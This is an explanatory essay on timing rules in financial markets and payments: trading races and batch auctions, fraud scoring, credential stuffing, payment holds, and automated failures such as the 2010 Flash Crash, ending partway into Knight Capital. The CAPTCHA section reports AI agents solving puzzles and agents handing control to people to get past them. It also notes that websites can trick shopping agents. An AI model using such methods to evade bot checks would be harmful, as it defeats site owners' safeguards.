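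Some later increases in speed did lower trading costs. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares several natural experiments. When a Swedish exchange offered firms better connections and market makers took them up, trading costs fell by 2 percent. A faster system at a Japanese exchange preceded a fall of 10 percent. But in the United States, costs fell by 2.6 percent when rain disrupted the microwave links that some snipers use. Speed seems to narrow spreads when it helps market makers cancel outdated quotes, and to widen them when it helps snipers trade on those quotes first.

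A theoretical result by Menkveld and Zoican, summarised in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), supports this reading. They found that a faster exchange lets market makers refresh old quotes sooner but also exposes them to more snipers. Which effect is larger depends on how often news arrives compared with how often ordinary investors do. A frequently traded share and a rarely traded one may therefore need different exchange speeds.

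The other defence of fast trading is that it keeps prices accurate. If prices fall in Chicago but not in London, someone who buys in London a second later pays too much. Snipers close that gap. But nobody invests or sells a pension because a price is correct five millionths of a second earlier, so firms keep spending on speed well past the point where the extra accuracy is useful. None of these estimates includes the risk of accidents from fast trading, such as the Flash Crash of 2010 and Knight Capital's runaway orders in 2012.

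### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed keeping computerized trading but replacing the exchange's first-come, first-served rule with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second.

If news makes the share worth 106p while the market maker is offering to sell at 101p, the market maker now has until the end of the interval to cancel. A sniper who is 10 millionths of a second faster profits from that lead only if the news arrives so late that the sniper's message can meet the deadline and the market maker's can't. With an interval of a tenth of a second, that happens in about one in 10,000 price jumps.

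Suppose the market maker misses the deadline anyway, and three snipers have sent orders.

| Order | Limit price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker sells | 101p | 1,000 |
| Firm A buys | 105p | 1,000 |
| Firm B buys | 104p | 1,000 |
| Firm C buys | 103p | 1,000 |

The exchange sets a price at which the number of shares offered equals the number wanted. At 103p, buyers want 3,000 shares and only 1,000 are for sale. Above 104p only firm A still wants to buy, so the price settles between 104p and 105p, say at 104.5p. The market maker loses 1.5p a share, compared with 5p in a continuous market. Firm B got nothing and would have done better to bid 105.5p, but firm A would then have done better to bid higher still. If they keep outbidding each other, the price approaches 106p and the profit from sniping disappears. The firms now compete on price, and submitting an order earlier within the interval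 gives them no advantage.

Indriawan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that ultra-frequent auctions give market makers too little time to react, so the race returns. Intervals that are too long keep investors waiting. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* lists two other theoretical teams that reached the same design conclusion as Budish and colleagues, but other models are less favourable. In *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation*, Ge and Yang found that batches make trading cheaper but prices more volatile.

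*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) objects that auctions make traders wait, citing Du and Zhu's calculation of the best trading frequency when news arrives unpredictably. They found that auctions should come far more often than news does, so that traders can respond promptly. This is a good argument against holding an auction every minute, but a weak one against holding one every tenth of a second. At that rate, the average order would wait a twentieth of a second, and there would be about 570 auctions for every race, since London's exchange had about one race a minute in each large share.

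Batching might change very little for ordinary investors. Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took the orders from a continuous market and matched them in one-second batches. The trades and prices were nearly the same. However, the test assumes that traders would have sent the same orders under batching, while the reform is meant to make snipers stop.

European trading venues have tried batch auctions alongside continuous trading. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes Turquoise, a London Stock Exchange platform that runs auctions at random moments every few seconds. In 2018 the European Union limited trading in dark pools, venues that do not display their orders, and some of that trading moved to periodic auctions that last less than a second.

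Zhang and Ibikunle (2021) found in *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* that Europe's auctions reduced what market makers lost to better-informed or faster traders, as the theory predicts. Trading still became more expensive overall, because the harm from the limits on dark pools outweighed the auctions' benefits. Traders who prefer sniping can also stay on the continuous exchange, so the auctions let others avoid the speed race but do not end it.

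### A coil of cable

IEX, an American trading platform that opened in 2013, introduced a deliberate delay, known as a speed bump. It ran incoming orders through about 60 kilometres of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delayed them by 350 millionths of a second.

A delay for everyone does not by itself prevent sniping. If the market maker's cancellation and the sniper's order both pass through the coil, whichever went in first still comes out first. IEX protects orders that follow the market price automatically. The exchange's own computer tracks prices elsewhere and adjusts these orders without going through the coil, so they have already been updated when a sniper's order emerges. In Schwartau's terms, the cable adds 350 millionths of a second to P, which is too short for a person to use but longer than the exchange's machines need for D and R.

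Orders of this kind need the protection because dark pools often trade at the midpoint of the public price, and some use an outdated version of that price. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research in which high-frequency traders were on the winning side of 96 to 99 percent of trades at outdated prices. The sums are smaller than in the open races. Aquilina and colleagues report an estimate of about £4.2 million a year in Britain.

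The SEC approved IEX as a full stock exchange in June 2016, after a fierce public argument, and decided that a delay of less than a thousandth of a second was compatible with its rule about immediate access. Budish had written to the commission urging it to consider batch auctions as well. In its first years as an exchange, IEX handled between 2 and 3 percent of American share trading. Its delay applied only to its own customers, and the race continued on the other exchanges.

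In July 2017 the New York Stock Exchange's owner copied the delay on its small market NYSE American, the former Amex. The delay drew little new business, and the exchange removed it in 2019. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* describes a model by Brolley and Cimon that may explain why a delay on one venue has wider effects than its owner intends. In the model, traders with fresh information move to the faster venue, where market makers face more of them and have reason to widen their spreads.

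Other exchanges proposed delaying only orders that take an existing quote, so that market makers could cancel at full speed. This directly targets sniping, but it also lets a market maker display an attractive price and withdraw it when a real investor tries to trade, so some large investors and trading firms objected. The US futures regulator let ICE Futures try a three-millisecond delay in gold and silver contracts in 2019, but the SEC rejected a four-millisecond delay on Cboe's EDGA stock exchange in 2020.

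### Taiwan speeds up

Taiwan's stock exchange, one of the twenty largest in the world, sped up trading instead. It had used batch auctions for years, and between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between them from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved overall. The exchange switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020.

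Indriawan and colleagues compared trading in Taiwan's hundred largest companies in the three months to January 2020 with trading in the same companies from May to July. Because the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, they matched each company with a similar one in South Korea, a nearby market of similar size where the authorities had responded to the pandemic in much the same way. They split the cost of trading into what market makers lose when the price moves against them after a trade and the remainder, which includes market makers' profits.

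| Cost to investors, in basis points | Auctions | Continuous | Change compared with Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to price moves | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Market makers' other costs and profit | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Total | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5.1% |

The losses rose by 81 percent in Taiwan alone but by 36 percent relative to the Korean companies, so a study without that comparison would have attributed too much of the increase to the switch from trading every five seconds to trading continuously. Investors' total costs rose only slightly because market makers' other costs fell, possibly because they could adjust their holdings at any moment. In the least frequently traded third of the companies, these savings offset the larger losses. Measures of how accurately prices reflected news gave mixed results.

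Trading volume increased, which Indriawan and colleagues attribute to sniping, since each successful snipe is also a trade. The Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* lists the immediate-or-cancel order, which trades at once or is cancelled, among the order types introduced on the same day as continuous trading. This order type is useful for sniping, and accounted for more than 90 percent of sniping attempts in the London data.

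But the researchers had no record of failed orders, so they could not see any races. Taiwan also taxes share sales at 30 basis points, or 15 for market makers. The average London race was worth 1.2 basis points, so a snipe of that size in Taiwan would not cover the tax unless the sniper planned to sell those shares anyway. Market makers' increased losses fit the theory, but something other than small races may have caused part of the increase.

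Two other readings of the switch are more favourable. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and that spreads fell. Citadel Securities, one of the world's largest high-frequency market makers, has an interest in the result, and it used Hong Kong for comparison instead of Korea. The measurements are also open to argument, because an auction has no running quotes and Indriawan and colleagues had to infer the spread from the orders left over after each one. Academic work summarised in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* found that smaller companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while large companies' shares changed little. Faster traders gained the most, and individual investors in the smaller companies lost more than before.

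That last result shows that a market can become cheaper overall while its slowest users do worse, so a timing rule's average effect is not enough to judge it by. None of this evidence tests the interval of a tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues proposed. Taiwan's auctions ran every five seconds, fifty times that interval, and some of the improvement in 2020 may have come from ending the five-second wait.

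### Exchanges that sell speed

A stock exchange sets the rules for everyone who trades on it, but some of its customers pay to be faster than others. They rent space for their computers next to the exchange's own and buy direct data feeds. *Engineered Simultaneity* gives figures for 2015 and 2016. A direct-feed subscriber saw a new price within tens of microseconds, while a trader who relied on the feed that combined all American exchanges waited about 1,128 microseconds. The combined feed has since become faster.

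The economists Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim examined why exchanges do not adopt batch auctions. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* summarizes their answer, which is that exchanges earn money from selling speed. Competition has driven trading fees close to zero, so the income from speed matters. An exchange that switched to batch auctions alone might win customers from its rivals. But if the rivals copied it, customers would spread out again and no exchange could sell speed any more. Exchanges can foresee this, so each has reason not to switch first.

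Exchanges may also have a financial motive for keeping continuous trading. It increased volume in Taiwan, and exchanges that charge by volume earn more from a market with sniping. Cboe, the only American operator to have gained approval for batch auctions by 2021, planned to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges and keep the continuous market running alongside them.

Exchanges therefore compete in a second race on top of the one between traders, and only a regulator has authority over both. But a regulator can slow traders down in ways that help snipers. Chinese exchanges watch closely for rapid orders and frequent cancellations, and investors there generally cannot sell a share on the day they buy it. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) explains that these rules burden market makers more than firms that take other people's quotes.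 A market maker has to revise its quotes constantly and keep its holdings small, while a firm that takes quotes needs far fewer messages. A rule against frequent cancellation also restricts the market maker's main defence against snipers. Fast trading in China therefore leans towards taking quotes rather than making markets.

### Auctioning time on blockchains

Blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions, have needed a way to order trades from the start. Ethereum, the main one for trading, adds a block of transactions about every twelve seconds. This resembles a batch auction, except that the trades within a block do not share one price and happen one after another, in an order the block's builder chooses. Traders pay builders for a place near the front, and builders compete by passing on much of that money to the network's operators.

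Many blockchain markets also have no market-making firm. A formula sets the price, which changes only when somebody trades. The formula cannot cancel a quote after news, so the people who fund it are like the slow market maker in the table above and lose to a sniper every time. Slowing a market protects only those who can use the extra time, and these funders cannot. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* reports research showing that more frequent blocks reduce their losses, because a smaller share of blocks then offers something to snipe.

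Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, went further and openly sells a head start. It used to process transactions in order of arrival, so traders competed to get their messages in first. Since April 2025, it has auctioned access to an express lane every minute. The winner's transactions skip the 200-millisecond delay applied to everyone else's.

In the earlier example, equally capable firms would bid close to the full £500 an hour for such a lane. This is an improvement because the network would collect money that the firms used to spend on cables and engineers, and that money can be put to another use. But investors would still pay the same £500 through the spread. An auction of time stops the wasteful spending on speed but not the sniping, whereas a batch auction is meant to stop both.

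### Rules and evidence in 2026

No large stock exchange has moved its main trading to frequent batch auctions. In the United States, IEX still delays orders with its coil, and in 2025 the SEC approved its plan for an options market with a similar delay, over the objections of Citadel Securities. In Taiwan, small investors can buy fractions of a standard lot in separate auctions held every five seconds. A 2026 reform proposal described by Taiwan News would shorten that interval to one second.

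Auctions that run beside a continuous market, as Europe's do, raise a different concern. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that auctions which import their prices from a continuous market contribute nothing to setting them. Such auctions depend on others to keep the continuous market going. A general switch to batch auctions would avoid the problem, because the auctions would then set prices themselves, but adding more auctions beside the continuous market would make it worse.

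Aldridge (2026), in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, ranks dark pools above open order books and batch auctions under moderate conditions, partly because traders who can see the queue waste effort on timing their orders. Batch auctions do worst in the model, and waiting time is one of the two reasons. That ranking depends on how much a short delay costs an investor, and it is hard to believe that a tenth of a second costs anything. The cost of sniping, however, has been measured, at least for London in 2015.

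Newer measurements are harder to get. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines public data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and finds separate transactions only a few millionths of a second apart. Races between traders are the leading explanation, but the trades could also be reactions to one another, or the exchange's own systems might bunch them together. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the public feed leaves out the orders that failed. The Financial Conduct Authority could identify races in London because it obtained the failed orders there.

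## Payment fraud and bots, from the 1990s to 2026

Banks automated their fraud checks because shoppers will not wait at a till while somebody reviews their purchase. Shops used to look up card numbers in printed lists of stolen cards and telephone the bank about large purchases. In 1992 HNC Software introduced Falcon, a neural network that scored card payments by how suspicious they looked. Banks now routinely score card payments before approving them.

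### One card payment

Suppose someone buys €80 shoes online. The shop's payment company sends the card number, the amount, the shop's identity and often some details of the buyer's device to the card network, which passes them to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the balance, and its model scores the payment by comparing it with the card's history, such as the usual amounts and places and the number of attempts in the past few minutes. The bank then compares the score with set thresholds to decide how to handle the payment.

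| Estimated chance of fraud | The bank's response |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | Approves the payment |
| 1% to 5% | Asks the customer to confirm with a passcode or in an app |
| Over 5% | Refuses, and may block the card |

A card payment usually takes a second or two unless the bank asks for confirmation, and the fraud model gets only a small part of that time. The model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) needs a few milliseconds per payment. Any extra delay affects every cardholder, as *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) points out, and well over 99 percent of them are honest.

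Only the scoring has to be this fast. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, tested a model on 1.85 million payments from a large bank and found that it worked about as well when they updated each card's spending patterns only once a week. The bank's staff therefore have days to examine and correct a model, even though they have no time to approve individual payments.

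The 5 percent threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. Approving a fraudulent payment loses €80. Refusing an honest one costs, say, €4 in lost fees and annoyance. If p is the chance of fraud, refusing is cheaper when

80p > 4(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 4.8 percent. Among payments right at that threshold, the bank turns away 20 honest customers for every thief. If the shoes cost €800 and a refusal still cost €4, the threshold would fall to 0.5 percent, and the bank would turn away 200.

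### Three and a half million reviewers

People made 111.05 billion payments with European cards in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB). About 17 million were fraudulent, or one in 6,500. Checking every payment by hand, at three minutes each, would take about 3.5 million reviewers working 1,600 hours a year, and every shopper would still wait at least three minutes.

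Software can narrow the search. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* describes a model that, under a strict limit on false alarms, caught 28 percent of the frauds in its test data and flagged 0.167 percent of the honest payments. 86 percent of its alarms were correct, but frauds made up 3.4 percent of the test data, more than 200 times their share of European card payments. At the same detection rates, a year of European payments would look like this:

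| Outcome | Payments |
|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 4.8 million |
| Frauds missed | 12.3 million |
| Honest payments flagged | 185 million |

Only one alarm in 40 would be correct. Europe's banks could afford the about 6,000 people needed to review all the alarms, but only because the software would approve more than 99.8 percent of payments by itself.

Figures on wrongly refused payments are much poorer than figures on fraud. Wedge and colleagues quote estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud was fraudulent, and that one customer in six had a valid payment refused in the past year. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments and Fraud Report* (2026), 65 percent of the online merchants surveyed estimated that between 2 and 10 percent of orders were wrongly refused. These estimates are partly guesses, since a customer whose order fails can simply shop elsewhere. The merchants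 still screen 21 percent of orders by hand, down from 25 percent in 2024, and refuse 18 percent of those. Shops that send out parcels have some hours to do this before the goods leave, but shops that sell downloads don't.

British banks stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025 but failed to stop another £595 million, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Since 2016, the average loss per case of fraud using stolen card details, mostly online, has fallen from £300 to £132, while the number of cases has more than doubled.

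Card fraud in Europe has nevertheless fallen as a share of spending, from 0.048 percent in 2008 to 0.028 percent in 2021, according to the ECB. The 2024 figure, 0.033 percent, comes from a different set of data. Stronger barriers are part of the reason for the fall. Chips made cards hard to copy, and EU law now requires a second proof of identity, such as a passcode, for many online payments. The ECB reported a 12 percent fall in fraud on remote card payments after that requirement came in.

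With the passcode, the human in the loop is the customer, who has only one payment to consider. Criminals have adapted by tricking customers into revealing their passcodes, which UK Finance describes as a common way to get past the check.

### A million stolen passwords

Thieves can also log in to accounts where customers have saved a card. One way is credential stuffing, in which bots take passwords stolen from one site and try them on others. It works because people reuse passwords, so a list from a hacked games forum will open some accounts at a shop or an airline.

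Suppose one in a thousand username and password pairs still works. A person trying one pair every 20 seconds, without sleeping, would take 231 days to test a million pairs and find about a thousand that work. A program trying 100 a second would take under three hours. Locking an account after five wrong passwords doesn't help, because the program tries each username only once. Blocking the program's internet address doesn't help much either if it sends its attempts through thousands of hijacked home computers.

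In 2023 attackers used credential stuffing to enter about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe. They then used a feature that connected relatives to get data on 6.9 million people.

The traditional defence is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs. The search engine AltaVista used distorted letters for this in 1997. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds that popular websites used, and compared the results with the best attacks in earlier research.

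| Puzzle | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| Google's checkbox | 3–5 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Google's picture grid | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha's picture grid | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

Bots were more accurate than people on all of these puzzles and usually faster. The exact gaps are uncertain because the bots and the people took different tests and websites change their puzzles. But a site that made its puzzles harder would probably have lost more customers than bots.

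Attackers still have to pay to get past CAPTCHAs. Services that employ people to solve them charge roughly a dollar per thousand, so an attacker would pay about $1,000 to try a million passwords and get into a thousand accounts. That is enough to deter someone who wants to post free advertisements, but too little to stop an attacker who can empty gift cards saved in the accounts.

Newer puzzles, which ask the visitor to drag, rotate or count objects, restored people's advantage for a while. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3 percent of them, and the best AI agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40 percent. But *AgentBay* (2025) describes a system in which an agent hands control to a person when it gets stuck. People stepped in for 15 to 30 seconds on average, and success rates rose above 95 percent. Agents have also improved since then, and *CaptchaArena* (2026) provides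 a large dataset for training them on interactive puzzles.

Many sites now use checks that most visitors never see. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores a visitor's behaviour, and Cloudflare's Turnstile tests the browser in the background. Other systems make each visitor's computer do a small calculation that one shopper will not notice but that adds up over a million login attempts. Passkeys are a stronger barrier because they replace the password with a secret key that stays on the customer's devices and is different for every site, so a thief has no password to try on other sites. Credential stuffing is still possible on sites that also accept passwords.

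### Customers who send a bot

In 2026 many of the bots that visit online shops are AI agents acting for customers, so a shop that blocks every bot turns away some buyers. These agents can now search for a product, fill in the delivery address and pay. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reports that Cheq, a security company, saw agent traffic grow a hundredfold. But Cheq sells verification of such agents, and the traffic could still be small if it was tiny to begin with.

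*Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Amazon banned Muse, Meta's assistant, while Shopify, which runs online shops for other companies, let it in. According to *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026), sites can also block a shopping agent by accident because they mistake it for a scraper, a program that copies their pages in bulk. Retailers may also have commercial reasons to keep agents out, since an agent can buy from a shop without looking at its advertisements.

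An agent that signs in with its owner's password looks much like credential stuffing, because in both cases software uses a person's login. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) reports that American Express warned customers in November 2026 that agents signing in this way might no longer be able to connect. Fraud models also have less evidence to use, because an agent has no habitual typing rhythm and may shop at 4 am from a data centre, which used to be good grounds for suspicion.

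The shop therefore needs to know whose bot it is dealing with and what the owner has allowed it to buy, which a CAPTCHA cannot show. Visa and Mastercard have introduced schemes in which approved agents identify themselves with digital signatures. A shop can check a signature in milliseconds, before the agent starts comparing prices or bargaining. But a valid signature does not prove that the owner wanted the purchase, because a dishonest website might have tricked the agent.

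### When the delay disappeared

Bank transfers used to be slow enough for people to stop some frauds. Before Britain introduced Faster Payments in 2008, an ordinary transfer took about three working days. A customer who realised the next morning that a caller had lied could ring the bank before the money arrived. Instant payment systems deliver the money in seconds, and the thief can move it on at once. Manila Bulletin's *InstaPay's speed blamed for rise in cyber fraud* (2026) quotes a Philippine credit-data company that says InstaPay, the country's instant system, is the main target for fraudsters. A second Philippine system, PESONet, still processes transfers in batches.

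Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, carries about 5.9 billion transactions a month. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the central bank's training material in which criminals took R$863,000 from five victims. The money left the first accounts within two to four minutes of arriving. It went through four transfers in under five hours and ended up in about twenty accounts.

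In Schwartau's terms, P for the first account was two to four minutes. A Brazilian bank needs one to three minutes to notify another bank, and it can start only after the victim has noticed and reported the fraud. In 2025 Brazil's official recovery process returned 9 percent of the money in the claims that banks accepted. Most of the rest had already left the account. Since May 2026 banks have also had to follow the money into later accounts. Zeimarani and colleagues project from a simulation that this would raise recovery to about 24 percent.

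European figures are less one-sided. From 2022 to 2024, the number of instant transfers rose by 98 percent and the number of frauds on them by 175 percent, so a larger share of them were fraudulent. But the value of those frauds rose by 59 percent, less than the 74 percent rise in the value of instant transfers. The average fraud was also smaller on instant transfers than on ordinary ones, partly because, as the EBA and ECB note, businesses use ordinary transfers more.

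Customers bore about 85 percent of fraud losses on European transfers in 2024, compared with 38 percent on cards. Much transfer fraud is authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal persuades the victim to send the money. Because the real customer is using their own device and password, most of the signs that fraud models detect are absent.

### Thirty minutes for a person to look

Criminals have never agreed to slow down, but they need banks to move stolen money, and governments can allow or require banks to wait before moving it. Spammers also relied on banks, so card networks could cut off those banks without the spammers' consent. Several countries have used laws on bank payments to restore some of the delay lost to faster payments.

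| Country | Delay | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30 minutes by day, 60 at night | The sending bank suspects fraud |
| South Korea | 30 minutes | Cash-machine withdrawals after a deposit of 1 million won or more |
| Singapore | 12 hours | A customer sets up a new digital security token |
| Singapore | 24 hours | Transfers would take more than half of a balance of S$50,000 or more within a day |
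| Britain | Up to four business days | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud |

An analyst can review a payment in thirty minutes, but only if one is free. In Brazil, a held payment goes through automatically if nobody decides in time. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated how much of the victims' money would be lost under two rules. The fixed rule blocks the most suspicious payments and sends a set share of the others to analysts. The flexible rule sends analysts fewer payments when their queue is long.

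| Checks on payments | Lost with six analysts | Lost with three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Fixed rule | 12.1% | 32.0% |
| Flexible rule | 22.1% | 31.4% |

With three analysts, 77 percent of the fixed rule's alerts expired, compared with 12 percent of the flexible rule's. Scheduling mattered as much as the number of analysts. For the same total hours, 52 percent of the fixed rule's alerts expired when analysts worked evenly around the clock, but only 2 percent did when their shifts followed the flow of payments.

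The low losses are optimistic, because the simulation assumes that every bank in the country follows the same rule and uses a model that is good at recognising fraud. Extra time helps analysts little if the model sends them the wrong payments. With a weaker model, the fixed rule still lost 57 percent. With the weakest, it blocked about 423,000 honest payments, and under the study's assumptions about the cost of a wrong refusal, those refusals did about seven times as much harm as all the fraud could have done.

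### Did the delays work?

South Korea provides the closest thing to a natural experiment. From 2019 its cryptocurrency exchanges voluntarily made customers wait before withdrawing assets. New customers, for instance, had to wait 72 hours after depositing money. Three exchanges, Bithumb, Coinone and Korbit, dropped the delay in late 2024 for users' convenience. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System*, telephone scammers then moved far more of their victims' money through the exchanges' bank accounts, and in May 2025 the three were preparing to bring the delay back.

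Cryptocurrency trading also boomed in late 2024, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. But the episode shows why a voluntary delay is hard to sustain. An exchange that makes customers wait risks losing them to competitors that don't, and only a rule for all exchanges removes that pressure.

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. Previously they had to complete or refuse it by the end of the next business day. Push payment fraud still rose by 19 percent in 2025, to £576 million, of which £461 million went through Faster Payments. It is unclear how the holds affected this total, because UK Finance does not separate held payments from the rest, and many of the scams that victims reported in 2025 had begun before banks had the power. New rules in October 2024 also made banks reimburse most victims, which may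 have encouraged more people to report fraud.

Losses to criminals who posed as the police or a bank fell by 18 percent, while losses to fake investments rose by 40 percent. A day's delay can ruin a scam in which a caller says that an account is in danger, because the caller needs the victim to act before thinking. A victim who has believed in a fake investment for months will probably still believe in it after the delay. Victims of romance scams made nearly ten payments each on average, and a bank that held the first payment for four days might well have released it.

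Singapore ran into the same limit. In late 2021 thieves stole S$13.7 million from customers of OCBC, one of its largest banks, partly by setting up security tokens on their own phones. The 12-hour delay on new tokens, introduced afterwards, gives customers time to see a warning and call the bank. But total scam losses rose from S$661 million in 2022 to S$1.1 billion in 2024. In more than four fifths of the cases reported in 2024, victims made the transfers themselves. The 24-hour rule for large withdrawals, which began in October 2025, applies to those transfers too.

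These rules delay honest customers' payments, and nobody appears to have measured the total delay. In Britain, Faster Payments carries more than five billion transfers a year, and victims of push payment fraud made about 486,000 of them in 2025, or roughly one in 10,000. If banks held one transfer in 1,000, more than nine out of ten of those held would be legitimate, even if the banks caught every fraud. Most people can wait a day to pay a builder, but a buyer whose deposit arrives late can lose a house. British banks must therefore explain a hold to the customer, unless the law forbids it, and cover any interest or charges that the delay causes.

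Criminals can also exploit fraud controls. Korean scammers have sent small sums from a victim's account to other people's accounts so that banks suspend the receiving accounts, then demanded money to have the suspensions lifted, according to The Asia Business Daily's *New Voice Phishing Scams on the Rise*.

More countries are considering delays. In February 2026 the Reserve Bank of India announced that it would consult on "lagged credits", under which some payments would reach the recipient after a delay. In the European Union, most payment providers in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers since October 2025. But under a political agreement reached in November 2025, receiving providers will also have to freeze suspicious payments, according to TechRadar's *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees*. That obligation will apply 21 months after the new law enters into force,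 according to PwC Legal.

A rule-maker can slow only the payments it controls. ATM Marketplace's *S Korea makes a move to foil phishing scams* (2012) reports that South Korea's cash-machine delay, ten minutes long when it was introduced in 2012, was meant to give the authorities time to suspend scammers' accounts. According to The Asia Business Daily, more scammers began collecting cash from victims in person as transfers became harder to exploit, and the country's financial regulator believes the restrictions contributed. Collecting cash limits a scammer to a few victims a day. In Britain, the number of fraudulent push payments sent abroad doubled in 2025 to about 12,300, and British rules do not apply once the money reaches a foreign bank.

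## Failures of automatic systems that outran their operators, 2010–2025

When a bank's fraud model makes a mistake, it turns away one shopper, who can try another card, but a fault in a trading system or in the software that protects computer networks can spread much further before anyone understands it. Five such faults between 2010 and 2025 disrupted the American stock market, nearly bankrupted a trading firm, crashed millions of computers and twice took a large share of the world's websites offline.

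In each case the operators had automated to keep up with rivals or attackers, and their systems lacked a check that would have limited the damage. If the check would have made them too slow to compete, the damage was a consequence of lock-in. If they could have added it and still kept up, the cause was ordinary bad engineering.

### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, with share prices already falling on bad economic news from Europe, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. According to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a timeline from the securities industry trade body SIFMA, the firm left the whole sale to software. The program's target was to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

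That rule works badly when the buyers are high-frequency firms that want to resell at once. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 1,800. If trading firms then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400 in the next minute, even though no one new wants to hold them. Something similar happened just after 2:45 pm. High-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than before, according to the joint report of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

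These firms traded much as they had on the three previous days, reacting quickly to price changes and keeping their holdings small. At first they bought from the selling program. After several minutes they began to sell too, competing with it for the few remaining buyers and steepening a fall they had not started.

At 2:45:28 pm the Chicago futures exchange's computer paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Traders could enter and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising, so the sale alone cannot explain the fall. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the joint report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market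 with orders he meant to cancel. He placed some of them that day, though economists disagree about how much those orders contributed to the fall.

Individual shares had no such pause. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, many firms held back when they reached safety limits in their own systems. Each limit protected the firm that set it, but together the limits removed most of the buyers and sellers. Orders were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers never expected anyone to accept. Some shares sold for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes before recovering, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

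Competitors' speed explains only part of the May 2010 flash crash. A high-frequency firm that kept its contracts while its rivals sold would have lost money, but no competitor was forcing the investment firm to sell quickly. An earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours, while this one took about twenty minutes. Adding a price limit to the program would have had little downside.

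### Halting everyone at once

American stock markets had had a circuit breaker, or automatic trading halt, since 1988. It required the Dow to fall by at least 10 percent, and on 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by about 9 percent. In June the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. That October CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago futures exchange, was still urging regulators to require uniform price limits and brief automatic pauses across stock and futures markets.

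In March 2020 the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading for fifteen minutes on each of four days, which was long enough for a person to look at the order book and telephone a colleague. Because the exchanges halted everyone together, no firm fell behind its competitors by waiting.

Trading halts can also cause trouble. On the morning of 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in American shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds while some of the shares in them were not trading. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. The breaker paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after a 7 percent fall, which gave investors a reason to sell before the market shut.

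### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost over $460 million after a technician failed to install new software on one computer. Knight had written the software to take part in a New York Stock Exchange trading programme for small investors that opened that morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

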